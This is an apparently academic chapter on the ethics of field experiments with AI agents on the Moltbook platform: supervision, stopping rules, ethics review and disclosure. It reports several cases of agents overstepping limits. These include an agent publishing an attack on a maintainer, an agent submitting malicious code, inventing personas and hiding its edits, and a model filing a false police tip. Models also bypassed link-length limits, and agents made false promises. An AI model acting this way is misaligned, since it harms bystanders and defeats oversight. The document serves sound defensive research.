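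Clustered assignment addresses contaminated comparisons by randomly assigning whole groups that have little contact with one another, rather than single agents. Submolts are an obvious group to use, since 85.6% of the agents studied by Feng and colleagues were active in only one. But agents can read posts in submolts where they never write, and Zenity Labs found that the default feed consisted mainly of posts from a few very large submolts. A post in one of those would reach every group. The design is more likely to work in small submolts, and researchers should check whether posts from the experiment have been copied elsewhere.

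Clustering also requires more agents for the same precision, because members of a group tend to resemble one another. Statisticians estimate that the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents in each group and ρ measures how alike their responses are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With 20 submolts of 50 agents each and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the 1,000 agents provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. A design that protects the comparison group may therefore expose more agents in total, and the team has to weigh that protection against the added exposure.

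Containment avoids much of this trade-off. Honeypots are deliberately vulnerable computers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Honeynet Project's *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2012) describes an early requirement, called data control, that researchers control what these computers could do to others. Kanich and colleagues similarly sent their proxies' traffic through a gateway that could block attacks on other sites. In a study of volunteers' agents, a filter can hold back posts and messages that contain study material. If the filter works, R outside the group is zero.

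Material that researchers post on the open site should expire. The harmless program in *Spamalytics* checked the computer's date and sent no signal from 2009 onwards, so forgotten copies could not keep sending signals to the team. Researchers on Moltbook can delete their posts on a set day, but copies and saved notes will remain, so researchers should also write the end date in each post, where a copy may preserve it. When the study ends, the team should replace any linked page with a short notice saying so. The team should also keep paying for the domain for several years so that nobody else can buy it and control what later visitors see.

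## Supervising the probe agent and stopping the study

Filters and expiry dates limit what a study's planned posts can do, but a probe agent can also take unplanned actions because its model chooses each action as the study runs. Some of those actions may reach people who don't know about the study.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new code. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice (Willison, 2026). It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

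The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh.

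Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the agent's operator, who said that when the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and left the agent running for six days afterwards.

Nobody has been able to check this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an agent. These are one man's estimates, but he has some evidence, including 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. If the operator did order the attack, the case is mostly ordinary harassment, but either way Shambaugh had no one to complain to.

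The agent could also edit the file that set its personality. One line in the file was "Don't stand down", and the operator didn't know when it had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, which may have influenced its edits. If a probe agent had the same freedom, its instructions at the end of a study could differ from the ones the researchers tested.

### A security test that reached a real project

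The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a more serious incident in July 2026 while measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

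The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

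That rate of about one in five would be a poor estimate for a typical probe agent. AISI had set a difficult hacking task, allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some of its prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. An agent that asks other agents about their habits has much less reason to deceive anyone.

The follow-up work is more worrying for researchers who plan to rely on written instructions. AISI recreated the incident and edited the agent's progress summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, add that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked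 directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Researchers should still tell a probe agent to leave people alone, but they also need a barrier that works when the agent doesn't follow that instruction.

### Ordinary web tasks that went wrong

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are less dramatic but closer to what a probe agent does, because many of the tasks were routine. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

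The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model sent the tip on 18 July, but the police website marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October.

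Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several other cases. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Anthropic had limited the length of links that a page-fetching tool would accept, partly to prevent attacks, and other models used free link-shortening services to get around the limit.

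Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A team studying a live platform needs access to that platform, but it can block every other site.

### Agents that ran a study on people

The organisers of the AI Village asked six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on people. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that the agents recruited 39 participants over two weeks for a study of how far people trust AI recommendations. The agents then discovered that they had left out the experimental condition. With nothing to compare, the study could not answer its question, and the participants had already given their time to it.

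An early plan included experiment rooms and time slots that one agent had made up, and payments the agents had no budget for. GPT-5 separately drafted a survey that promised payment and cited an ethics review board, neither of which existed. It never showed the draft to participants or the other agents.

The organisers had planned not to intervene, but they sent the agents three messages to stop them from misleading people. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, an AI-written timeline labelled as possibly containing errors, says one correction concerned the agents' promise of confidentiality, which they had made even though the Village publishes what they do.

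### Permissions and approval

Suppose a team wants to run two labelled probe agents on Moltbook for 14 days, each posting ten questions or replies a day. The team expects about 200 other agents to answer.

The probes only need to read and post on Moltbook. The team can put the probes' machine behind a gateway that allows connections only to Moltbook and the model's provider. The probes get no email, web browser or command line, and can't change their own instruction files. A small posting program holds the Moltbook access key, so a probe can submit text but can't use the key for anything else. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of bans, because whoever writes the bans may forget something, as Anthropic did with forms.

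The machine shouldn't contain the researchers' names or private documents either. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an OpenClaw agent that named the institute and inferred the identity of one of its operators from inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), despite measures to prevent this. A probe that learns such details might post them.

A human should approve each message that could reach a person. Researchers often can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a reply on Moltbook, so the simplest rule is to have the approver review every message. At two minutes each, 20 messages a day take 40 minutes. Reviewing 500 would take more than 16 hours, and a tired approver would soon approve them without reading carefully. The posting program should therefore cap daily messages at the number an approver can read properly. Moltbook's published limit of one post per half hour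 would allow the two probes 96 posts a day, so the team needs its own lower limit.

Approvers have to check facts as well as tone. The Zurich team's reviewers approved Reddit comments containing invented life stories because the comments seemed harmless. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how agents in the AI Village turned a polite rejection from the charity Heifer International into evidence that their benefits checker was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling outsiders that the charity was using the checker to check more than 100 million people. An approver who saw only the last message might have found it plausible, so approvers also need to see the source of any factual claim.

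### Logs, contacts and the person who can stop it

The log should record what each probe reads and writes, every connection it attempts and who approved each message. The team should store the log where the probes can't alter it, since the agent in AISI's test tried to cover up what it had done. Reviewers should judge a probe mainly by its actions, because a reassuring explanation in the log may be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people they targeted were simulated.

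Somebody must also read the log while the study is running. The false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic dates the earliest of its separate cybersecurity incidents to April but did not begin reviewing the transcripts until 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. In all these cases, people stopped the work quickly once somebody knew there was a problem.

Automatic checks can shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A small team may not be able to build a similar program, but its gateway can at least send an alert whenever it blocks a connection.

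Each probe's profile should list a contact address that a person monitors, and the probe should never answer complaints. One named person, with a deputy, should be able to stop the study without asking the lead researcher, whose paper may depend on the study continuing. Shambaugh suspects that Rathbun's operator was too interested in the "social experiment" to end it. The probes shouldn't run when neither the named person nor the deputy is available.

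To stop the agent, the supervisor should revoke its posting key, cancel any scheduled tasks and freeze the machine so that others can examine it later. A message telling the agent to stop is not enough. Kozobarich reports that AI Village agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and treated it as gaslighting when people told them it didn't exist. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to set up its own timed reminders for almost everything, so closing one conversation would not have stopped it. The team should rehearse and time the shutdown before the study.

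### Sample stopping rules

A team should write its stopping rules before the first post, because raising a limit is tempting once the study is close to it. The numbers below are examples that fit the two-probe study.

| Trigger | How the team notices | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One complaint from anyone | A person checks the inbox and replies every two hours | Pause both probes and answer within a day |
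| One unplanned contact with a person | The approver sees it in a draft or reply, or the gateway log shows it | Pause both probes; end the study if a probe has contacted someone outside Moltbook |
| Replies from 400 agents, twice the planned reach | A script counts different accounts every hour | Stop posting for good |
| Ten copies of a probe's post | A script searches for an unusual phrase every hour | Stop posting for good |
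| One attempt to reach a forbidden site | The gateway blocks it and sends an alert | Pause both probes until a person has read the log |
| One false promise or claim that gets past the approver | A second person reads the day's posts | Pause both probes and post a correction |
| Ten minutes without a working log, or nobody on duty | A separate program checks both | The posting key stops working automatically |

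During a pause the probes neither read nor post, but the team keeps watching for replies and copies. Someone who will not be an author of the paper should decide whether to restart.

The complaint rule will probably interrupt many harmless studies. If each of 200 operators has a 1% chance of complaining about any research at all, there is an 87% chance of at least one complaint. A hostile operator could also complain repeatedly to sabotage the work. The team can limit the disruption by scheduling a few spare days and resuming once it has dealt with the complaint. Waiting for a second or third complaint would be worse, because most affected operators may never find out which account was responsible. A complaint written by an agent should count too, since its operator may have dictated it.

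"Unplanned contact" also needs a definition, because some replies on Moltbook will come from people. For this study it could mean a private message, any contact outside the platform, or a reply whose writer claims to be a person. If several writers say they are people, the team should stop treating the study as one about agents.

The limit on reach is approximate because agents can read a post without replying. If one reader in five replies, 400 replies mean about 2,000 readers. The team can also overshoot the limit between counts. If 20 new agents reply each hour, the overshoot will be at most about 20 with hourly counts but could reach 480 with daily counts. Copies may keep spreading after the probes stop, so both limits should be well below the largest number the team could accept.

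No rule in the table detects harm on an operator's own computer unless the operator complains.

### What clean-up can and cannot undo

The team can revoke the agent's keys, delete its posts, close its accounts and ask the platform to remove anything that remains. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users it had interacted with. A complete log makes this much easier, because an agent may have opened accounts or left files that nobody planned for. People should do the clean-up, since a probe agent that has misbehaved may hide evidence or create new problems.

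Deleting a post doesn't change what readers already believe. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with Rathbun, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case with quotations that an AI had made up and that were attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, but not everyone who had read the article would have learned of this.

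Clean-up can also destroy evidence, so a team should save dated copies of the posts, the log and the probe's settings before it removes anything. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. If a post attacked or misled somebody, that person should have a say in whether the team removes it or leaves it up with a correction. The team can delete a bystander's replies from its research data, although it may need to keep a restricted copy until it finishes investigating.

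### What supervision does to the results

Supervision interferes least when the probe is only a way of asking questions, because the team is then studying the other agents, which don't know that a person approved each message. The main difference is the delay, but a reply that waits half an hour for approval won't look unusual on Moltbook, which recommends that agents visit every 30 minutes. The team can hold every message for the same half hour so that difficult messages don't arrive later than easy ones.

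The approver should accept or reject drafts without editing them, because an edited message is partly a person's work. Even so, if the approver blocks the most provocative tenth of the drafts, the study will probably underestimate how strongly other agents react to an unsupervised probe. The team should therefore report how many drafts it blocked and why. Blocked drafts still show what the probe would have said, but not how anyone would have answered.

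Intervening harms a study more when the probe's own behaviour is the subject. The AI Village organisers had kept people out of the agents' chat to see what the agents could do alone. When they intervened to protect participants, they also suggested ways of recruiting, and those proved the most effective. The 39 participants are therefore weak evidence of what the agents could have achieved without help. The organisers were still right to intervene, but they could have influenced the results less by correcting the false promises without giving recruitment advice.

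A researcher could object that many real agents have careless operators, so a study of closely supervised agents would miss the behaviour that matters most. AISI had allowed open internet access for a similar reason, to see what a capable attacker could do with the same tools. It now requires a specific justification for that access.

Researchers can study that behaviour in a closed copy of the platform with invented people. When AISI recreated its incident in simulation, Mythos 5 again attacked its targets, but no real maintainer had to deal with the attacks. One weakness of the method is that the model often reasoned, correctly, that the people were simulated. But it had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model seems to know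 it is in one.

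## Choosing a form of ethics review

The people who write a study's stopping rules usually want the study to go ahead. Ethics review gives someone without that interest a say before the study starts. But the usual reviewers often have no authority over studies on live agent platforms, so researchers may have to find or set up another form of review.

### What a university board can decide

An American institutional review board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It can also suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Under the Common Rule, researchers need approval before they begin and again before they change the design, unless they must act at once to protect a participant. Boards elsewhere can have less power. The committee in Zurich, for example, could only advise the Reddit researchers.

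An American board has these powers only over research with human subjects, so it first decides whether a study has any. It may decide that a study of agents has none, in which case it doesn't have to consider the study's risks.

Even when a study has human subjects, a review board following the Common Rule isn't supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. It can consider whether a prompt injection would harm the operators in the study, but not the risk that criminals will later copy the technique from the paper.

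Many companies, independent groups and hobbyists have no review board to ask. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, notes that privately funded research on people is largely free of research ethics rules, and that police forces also run trials with little oversight. Universities can exploit this gap through joint projects, for example by having a company run the experiment while a professor only analyses the results. A hobbyist like the operator of MJ Rathbun can start a "social experiment" without asking anybody. Private researchers can pay an independent board for a review, but they are seldom required to get one.

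### Privacy questions that read like legal threats

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University studied how websites were applying the GDPR and California's privacy law. Both laws let people ask what data an organisation holds about them, but few sites explain how they handle such requests.

The team's software picked sites from a public popularity ranking and from lists of sites that track visitors. It then looked for the right email address at each site and scored its confidence in that address. It sent nothing if confidence was low, an email describing the study if confidence was higher, and one or several emails imitating questions from ordinary users if confidence was higher still. Mayer, the Princeton computer scientist who led the study, compared the imitation emails to "secret shopper" research.

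Princeton's board read an application describing these methods and decided that the study was not human subjects research. The definition covers only people "about whom" researchers obtain information. The study was about websites' policies, and the emails did not ask for personal information, so the board's reading is defensible.

But somebody had to read each email. According to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, the messages didn't mention Princeton or a study, asked for a reply within 45 days, and made some recipients fear regulators or a lawsuit. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* adds that the recipients included nonprofits and bloggers, who are less likely than large companies to have a lawyer. The title of one critic's essay, *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too*, summarizes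 the objection to the board's finding. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, warned that the study might have made it harder for people to use their privacy rights. This could happen if sites became suspicious of genuine requests.

The team stopped sending emails on 15 December 2021 and told recipients to disregard the earlier ones. It deleted all the responses on 31 December. Recipients had therefore spent time and worried over a study whose data the team discarded. Mayer apologised and promised to write a case study and teach it to students.

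The team was already sending an honest version of the email to some sites, so it could have avoided much of this by first running a small trial comparing that version with the imitation. The trial would have shown whether the deception produced better information, and the first complaints would have come from dozens of people instead of a much larger group.

### Deliberately flawed patches for Linux

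The kernel, or core, of the widely used Linux operating system depends on outside contributors, who send in patches (proposed code changes) for maintainers to review. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could abuse this process. Their "hypocrite commits" were small patches that seemed to fix a minor fault but could introduce a hidden security flaw.

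The researchers sent the patches under false identities. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), a leading computer security conference, later traced five patches to the two email accounts they used. Three were flawed, and the maintainers rejected them, though not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws. The fourth was valid and became part of Linux. The fifth was unrelated to the study and was sent from one of the accounts by mistake. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches and says all were stopped during review, which doesn't match the committee's account of the valid one.

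The researchers did not consult their university's board beforehand. Their paper scored in the top 5% of submissions to IEEE S&P. One committee member briefly mentioned an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. In November 2020 the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter, and critics objected that they had experimented on maintainers without consent. The conference chairs then told the researchers to consult the board. It decided that the study was not human subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

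The dispute resumed in April 2021, when the same research group sent more patches, which were poor but honest attempts to fix bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, mistook them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that over 80 developers reviewed the university's past work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, they checked 435 contributions and found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered.

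The three flawed patches created far more work for the maintainers than reviewing three patches, because nobody could tell which contributions were honest anymore. The reaction was also unfair to some people at the university. Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, wrote to the project's mailing list that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the developers owed the university an apology too.

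IEEE S&P then investigated. It concluded that the study had broken the Menlo Report's principles and that an experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm. It also found the evidence for the paper's main claims unconvincing. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it, the university apologised, and the conference announced a standing ethics committee for 2022.

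The boards at Princeton and Minnesota went wrong for different reasons. The Minnesota researchers went to their board after the experiment, and IEEE S&P found that they had given it too little detail. An earlier and fuller application might have led to a different answer. Princeton's board had a description of the methods but still missed the harm, because the definition led it to consider whom the data was about rather than the person reading the email. A researcher who tells a board that a Moltbook study is "about programs" could easily get the same answer.

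### What current guidance covers

We searched for guidance from 2026 on field studies of other people's agents and found none. The US Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived and has not replaced it.

Several recent documents address related questions. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026) is a university guide for researchers who use AI in studies of people. Condom-Tibau and colleagues include consent and minimal harm among the requirements for a good social media experiment, but they wrote their comparison from the experimenter's point of view and excluded participants' burden and welfare.

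NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has authors complete a checklist that covers risks to study participants and review board approval. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) answered "N/A" because it analysed published text and records of agents' actions and recruited no outside participants. That answer was reasonable for that paper, but a team that had posted to a thousand strangers' agents could also answer "N/A" if its board had decided that the study involved no human subjects.

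### Six ways to fill the gap

| Proposal | What it would catch | Who would run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider remits for ethics boards | Harm to operators and bystanders who aren't human subjects | Universities, with technical advisers | More applications to read |
| Review of real-world technology tests | Risky trials by companies and public bodies | A regulator or an outside committee | New rules and staff |
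| A board for experiments on AIs | Needless deception or distress, if models have interests | AI companies, consultants or a regulator | Effort that may protect nobody |
| Preregistration | Selective reporting and undisclosed changes of plan | Researchers, with pressure from journals and funders | More planning |
| Conference ethics review | Unethical studies that have reached the publication stage | Volunteer reviewers | Reviewers' time |
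| Consultation with platforms and communities | Burdens and local rules that outsiders overlook | Researchers, moderators and operators | Slower starts, and possible vetoes |

Widening review boards' remit would most directly address what went wrong at Princeton. Mollen cites a 2022 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which found that many AI projects escape review because boards traditionally look only at human subjects. A university could fix this by adding one question to its application form, asking whether the study's messages can reach a person or change what a person's software does. If the answer is yes, the board would consider the risks even if the legal definition doesn't apply.

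Mollen would go further and hold private and public research to similar standards, because someone harmed by an experiment is no better off if a company ran it. But a later thesis, *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), argues that existing norms cannot simply carry over to real-world tests. When a city tests an experimental camera on a public street, people can't easily withdraw without avoiding the street. People who run agents on Moltbook are in a similar position if leaving a study means leaving the site, so reviewers would have to rely more on limits to a study's size and duration. New rules of this kind could cover a campaign like Zenity's, but they would be hard to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist.

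The proposed board for experiments on AI systems would protect the models. Its reviewers might ask researchers to seek a model's agreement before a potentially harmful procedure and to watch for signs of distress. These steps are more practical inside an AI company than on Moltbook, where researchers can't see inside a stranger's agent. The board would also miss most of the harms that operators care about. It might not object, for example, to a study that wasted an operator's money without distressing the agent. Since nobody knows whether current agents have interests, the board makes more sense as an addition to other forms of review than as a replacement.

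### Committing to a plan in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a template for agent studies. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and how many prompts and models they had already tried. If they plan to adjust the study after a pilot, they would also record the rule for doing so.

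Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong anchoring effect, none, or the reverse. A researcher who tried many versions and reported only one could therefore support almost any conclusion.

Some economists doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse, because researchers can keep trying versions until one works. On a live platform, the extra versions also affect other people. A team that tests 15 prompts on 100 agents each has contacted 1,500 agents, even if it reports only the last 100.

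Vaccaro argues for preregistration mainly as a way to make results credible, so a team on a live platform would need to add the study's maximum reach and stopping rules to its plan. A preregistered plan can still be unethical. The Linux researchers could have registered every flawed patch before sending it. Operators who found a public plan might change their agents' behavior, but some registries let researchers keep a plan private until the study is over.

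### Review by conferences and communities

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examined ethics review at four leading security conferences, using 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers. Three of the conferences now have ethics committees. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it, question the authors and make a recommendation, but the programme chairs decide. IEEE S&P had announced a more powerful committee in 2021, one that would be able to reject papers.

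Conferences can reach researchers whose institutions have no ethics board, and they can get authors' attention quickly. When USENIX Security made a section on ethics compulsory for 2025, over 20% of papers in the first round were rejected, mainly because the section was missing. But a paper without the section may still report an ethical study, and several of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too many rules could lead authors to let a language model write the section. The larger weakness is that conferences usually review a study after the experiment has been run. Hantke and colleagues mention a proposal for federated review boards that would look at studies at an early stage.

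Researchers can consult a community before their study affects anyone. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* show what a community might tell them. Anyone may study the project's public code and messages, but research on developers' behaviour needs their explicit agreement. Developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones. The guidelines also discourage surveys because developers already get too much email and gain little from answering, though a university board would probably see very little risk in a short survey.

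Moltbook has no obvious equivalent of the kernel's advisory board, which answers researchers' questions. A team would have to approach Meta, the moderators of the submolts involved and some operators separately. Consultation also works badly when the platform is what researchers are studying, because the company could refuse permission or change its behaviour.

For most agent experiments, review by a board with a wider remit and some consultation would prevent the most harm, because both happen before the agents post anything. Preregistration takes little extra work. Conference review is mainly useful for studies that nobody else has checked.

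### The case against more review

One objection to board review is the delay it causes. Moltbook's terms changed completely within seven weeks of its launch, and its content changed a great deal within months. A board that takes two months to decide could approve a study of conditions that no longer exist. Boards can reduce the delay by approving common designs in advance and deciding quickly on low-risk studies. Researchers can also begin urgent work in a closed laboratory while they wait.

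Another objection is that many boards don't understand the technology. IEEE S&P's programme committee wrote that some issues in computer security, such as how to disclose a vulnerability responsibly, may be completely unfamiliar to boards. A board without technical knowledge could approve posting a friendly comment without realising that agents might treat it as an instruction. It could also reject a safe replay of recorded posts because the application mentions attacks. Adding a technical reviewer would help prevent both mistakes, as long as the application is complete. An expert on Minnesota's board could not have assessed the details that the researchers left out.

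The objection about fairness is harder to answer. In the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), published by the Linux news site LWN, one reader pointed out that the flawed patches could as easily have come from a private individual or an intelligence agency, who would never have disclosed them. Companies can run similar tests on their own users without approval. Mollen notes the related puzzle that scientists need approval to interview people but journalists don't. If review mainly stops researchers who would have published their findings, the public may learn less about the dangers without being any safer.

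Earlier in the same discussion, one of the researchers who first complained about the Linux paper argued that publicly funded universities must meet a higher standard than private businesses, and that researchers can't be the only judges of their own experiments. This is a good reason for universities to review their research, but it doesn't make the unequal burden fair. Mollen proposes extending review to the organisations that now escape it, which will probably take years. Attackers will never apply for approval, but they risk prosecution, so they aren't a sensible standard for researchers.

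However, boards should take the harm of blocking useful studies more seriously, because people notice it less often than the harm from studies that boards approve. If a team suspects that a platform promotes scams, its application should estimate how many operators could lose money during the review, and the board should weigh that estimate against the study's risks.

### A review in three tiers

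The tiers below illustrate how reviewers could match their effort to the risk. They are not an existing standard. A group without a university board could have a panel of outsiders apply them, but such a panel can't replace a board where the law requires one.

1. **Open participation.** A labelled account makes true statements and asks ordinary questions. One technically knowledgeable reviewer from outside the team decides within a week, after the board has settled whether the operators are human subjects.
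2. **Harmless perturbation.** The team changes what agents see, but doesn't mislead them or ask them to act. Three reviewers, at least one of them technical, decide within three weeks and consult a moderator.
3. **Deception or induced action.** The team misleads agents or tries to get them to do more than reply, such as open a link. The full board or a panel of five decides, including an operator with no ties to the team. The default answer is no unless the team can show that volunteers or a laboratory could not answer the question.

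When reviewers disagree about the tier, they use the higher one.

Suppose a team wants to know how Moltbook agents choose plug-ins, which add abilities to an agent but can contain malicious code. It plans to question 100 agents, add a comment about safety to some discussions, and advertise a fake plug-in to see how many agents install it. The reviewers assess all three parts as one plan, because parts that look harmless separately may cause harm in combination.

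**The questions** belong in the first tier. The board expects some operators to answer personally, so it treats operators as human subjects, but US rules exempt many simple surveys from full review. The reviewer objects to one question, "Has a plug-in ever caused your operator trouble?", because an agent might answer with a story about its operator's bank account. The team replaces it with "What do you check before installing a plug-in?" and can begin after a week.

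**The comments** go to the second tier. The team wants to add a labelled comment to a random half of the 80 plug-in discussions it has found, saying that the plug-in's page names its publisher. It will then count how often later replies mention the publisher. The comment is true and contains no command, but the technical reviewer points out that a new comment may push a discussion up the feed, and that agents could take a university's remark as an endorsement. If one in 20 of the plug-ins were malicious, the team would be promoting about two malicious plug-ins. The reviewers approve the comments on condition that the team checks every plug-in first, drops any discussion of a suspicious one, and states in each comment that the university hasn't tested the plug-in. A moderator asks the team to post no more than five comments a day, so posting all 40 will take eight days.

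**The fake plug-in** falls into the third tier because the team would pose as a satisfied user and try to get software onto strangers' computers. The team argues that the plug-in only reports that it has been installed. The panel replies that operators would still have unknown code on their machines, that other agents might recommend it, and that the team could not remove it. The plug-in's legality is also doubtful, since Moltbook can't give permission on behalf of the computers' owners.

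The panel then asks what the team would lose by using volunteers. The team could recruit 150 operators who agree to let their agents see some false recommendations. A filter would show the advertisement only to those agents, and would record and block any attempt to install the plug-in. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The team would not learn how the most careless operators' agents behave, but it can't name a decision that depends on knowing this. The panel rejects the live version and approves the one with volunteers. It also tells the team to finish asking its questions before it posts any comments, because agents that have just read about publishers may mention them for that reason alone.

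## Telling platforms, operators and the public

When a review panel approves a study, people outside the panel don't automatically find out about it. The people the study affects need different information at different times, and for most of them a paper published a year later comes too late.

| Stage | Whom to tell | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The platform, and anyone who reads the probe's posts | Which accounts belong to the study, who runs them and for how long |
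| During | Anyone affected by something unplanned | What happened, what to do now and whom to contact |
| After | Operators whose agents took part | What the study did, what data it holds and how to have them deleted |
| At publication | Affected parties first, then everyone | The results, how the team got them and what went wrong |

### Asking the platform and labelling the account

A team should write to the platform while the team can still change its plans if the platform refuses, and shouldn't treat silence as permission. Once the platform has answered, the team can label its accounts.

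The label on a study account has to be where agents will read it. In the data that Gautam and colleagues collected from Moltbook, each post includes its author's name, but the profile description is in a separate record. An agent that fetches only the feed would probably see the name and miss an explanation in the profile, so the label should be in the account name.

Failure First, an AI safety research project, ran openly labelled experiments on Moltbook. Its team first sorted 1,497 posts by attack pattern and concluded that stories and philosophical arguments influenced agents more than technical tricks did. It then published eight posts under its research identity, for four experiments:

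- **Framing.** Three posts made the same argument, that many limits on AI are untested, in philosophical, technical and narrative terms.
- **Community.** The team looked at whether the same content gets different responses in different submolts.
- **Inoculation.** The team asked whether naming a form of attack makes agents more resistant to it.
- **Spread.** The team watched for agents reusing an invented term, "decorative constraints", for safety measures that look protective but that nobody has tested under attack.

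The team planned to count votes and comments, and to compare each agent's language before and after it saw the posts. It promised to publish early results and details of its methods on its Moltbook research page. With only eight posts, any differences will be hard to interpret, because a post can do well due to its title or the time it was posted.

The label showed readers who had written the posts, but it didn't inform operators that the team would track changes in their agents' writing, and the launch announcement doesn't mention asking them. Although the text was public, the team had chosen what the agents would read and had said this exposure might make some of them more susceptible to attack, so an operator could reasonably object. The team could have invited the operators of agents that commented to take part, tracked individual agents only where the operator agreed, and reported group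 averages for the rest.

### When a label changes the answer

An agent may respond differently to a declared researcher than to a stranger, for example by being more careful, cooperating more or starting to discuss experiments. A team can measure this in a closed laboratory by showing agents the same recorded feed with and without the label that identifies the researcher. With 400 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference in response rates is six or seven percentage points, so the test would detect only large effects.

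The label also matters less when a study compares posts that all carry it. If agents are generally wary of researchers, they should respond less to all three of Failure First's framings. The comparison is biased only if the label affects one framing more than another, for example because agents expect researchers to write technically.

If a label would still spoil the measurement, there are three partial solutions.

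**Delayed disclosure** means the team reveals the account's purpose only after the study. Operators lose the chance to refuse, and a team whose study went badly may be tempted to keep quiet. To prevent that, the team can write the disclosure notice in advance and give it to someone outside the team, such as a member of the ethics board, who will publish it on a fixed date. The delay should be as short as the measurement allows.

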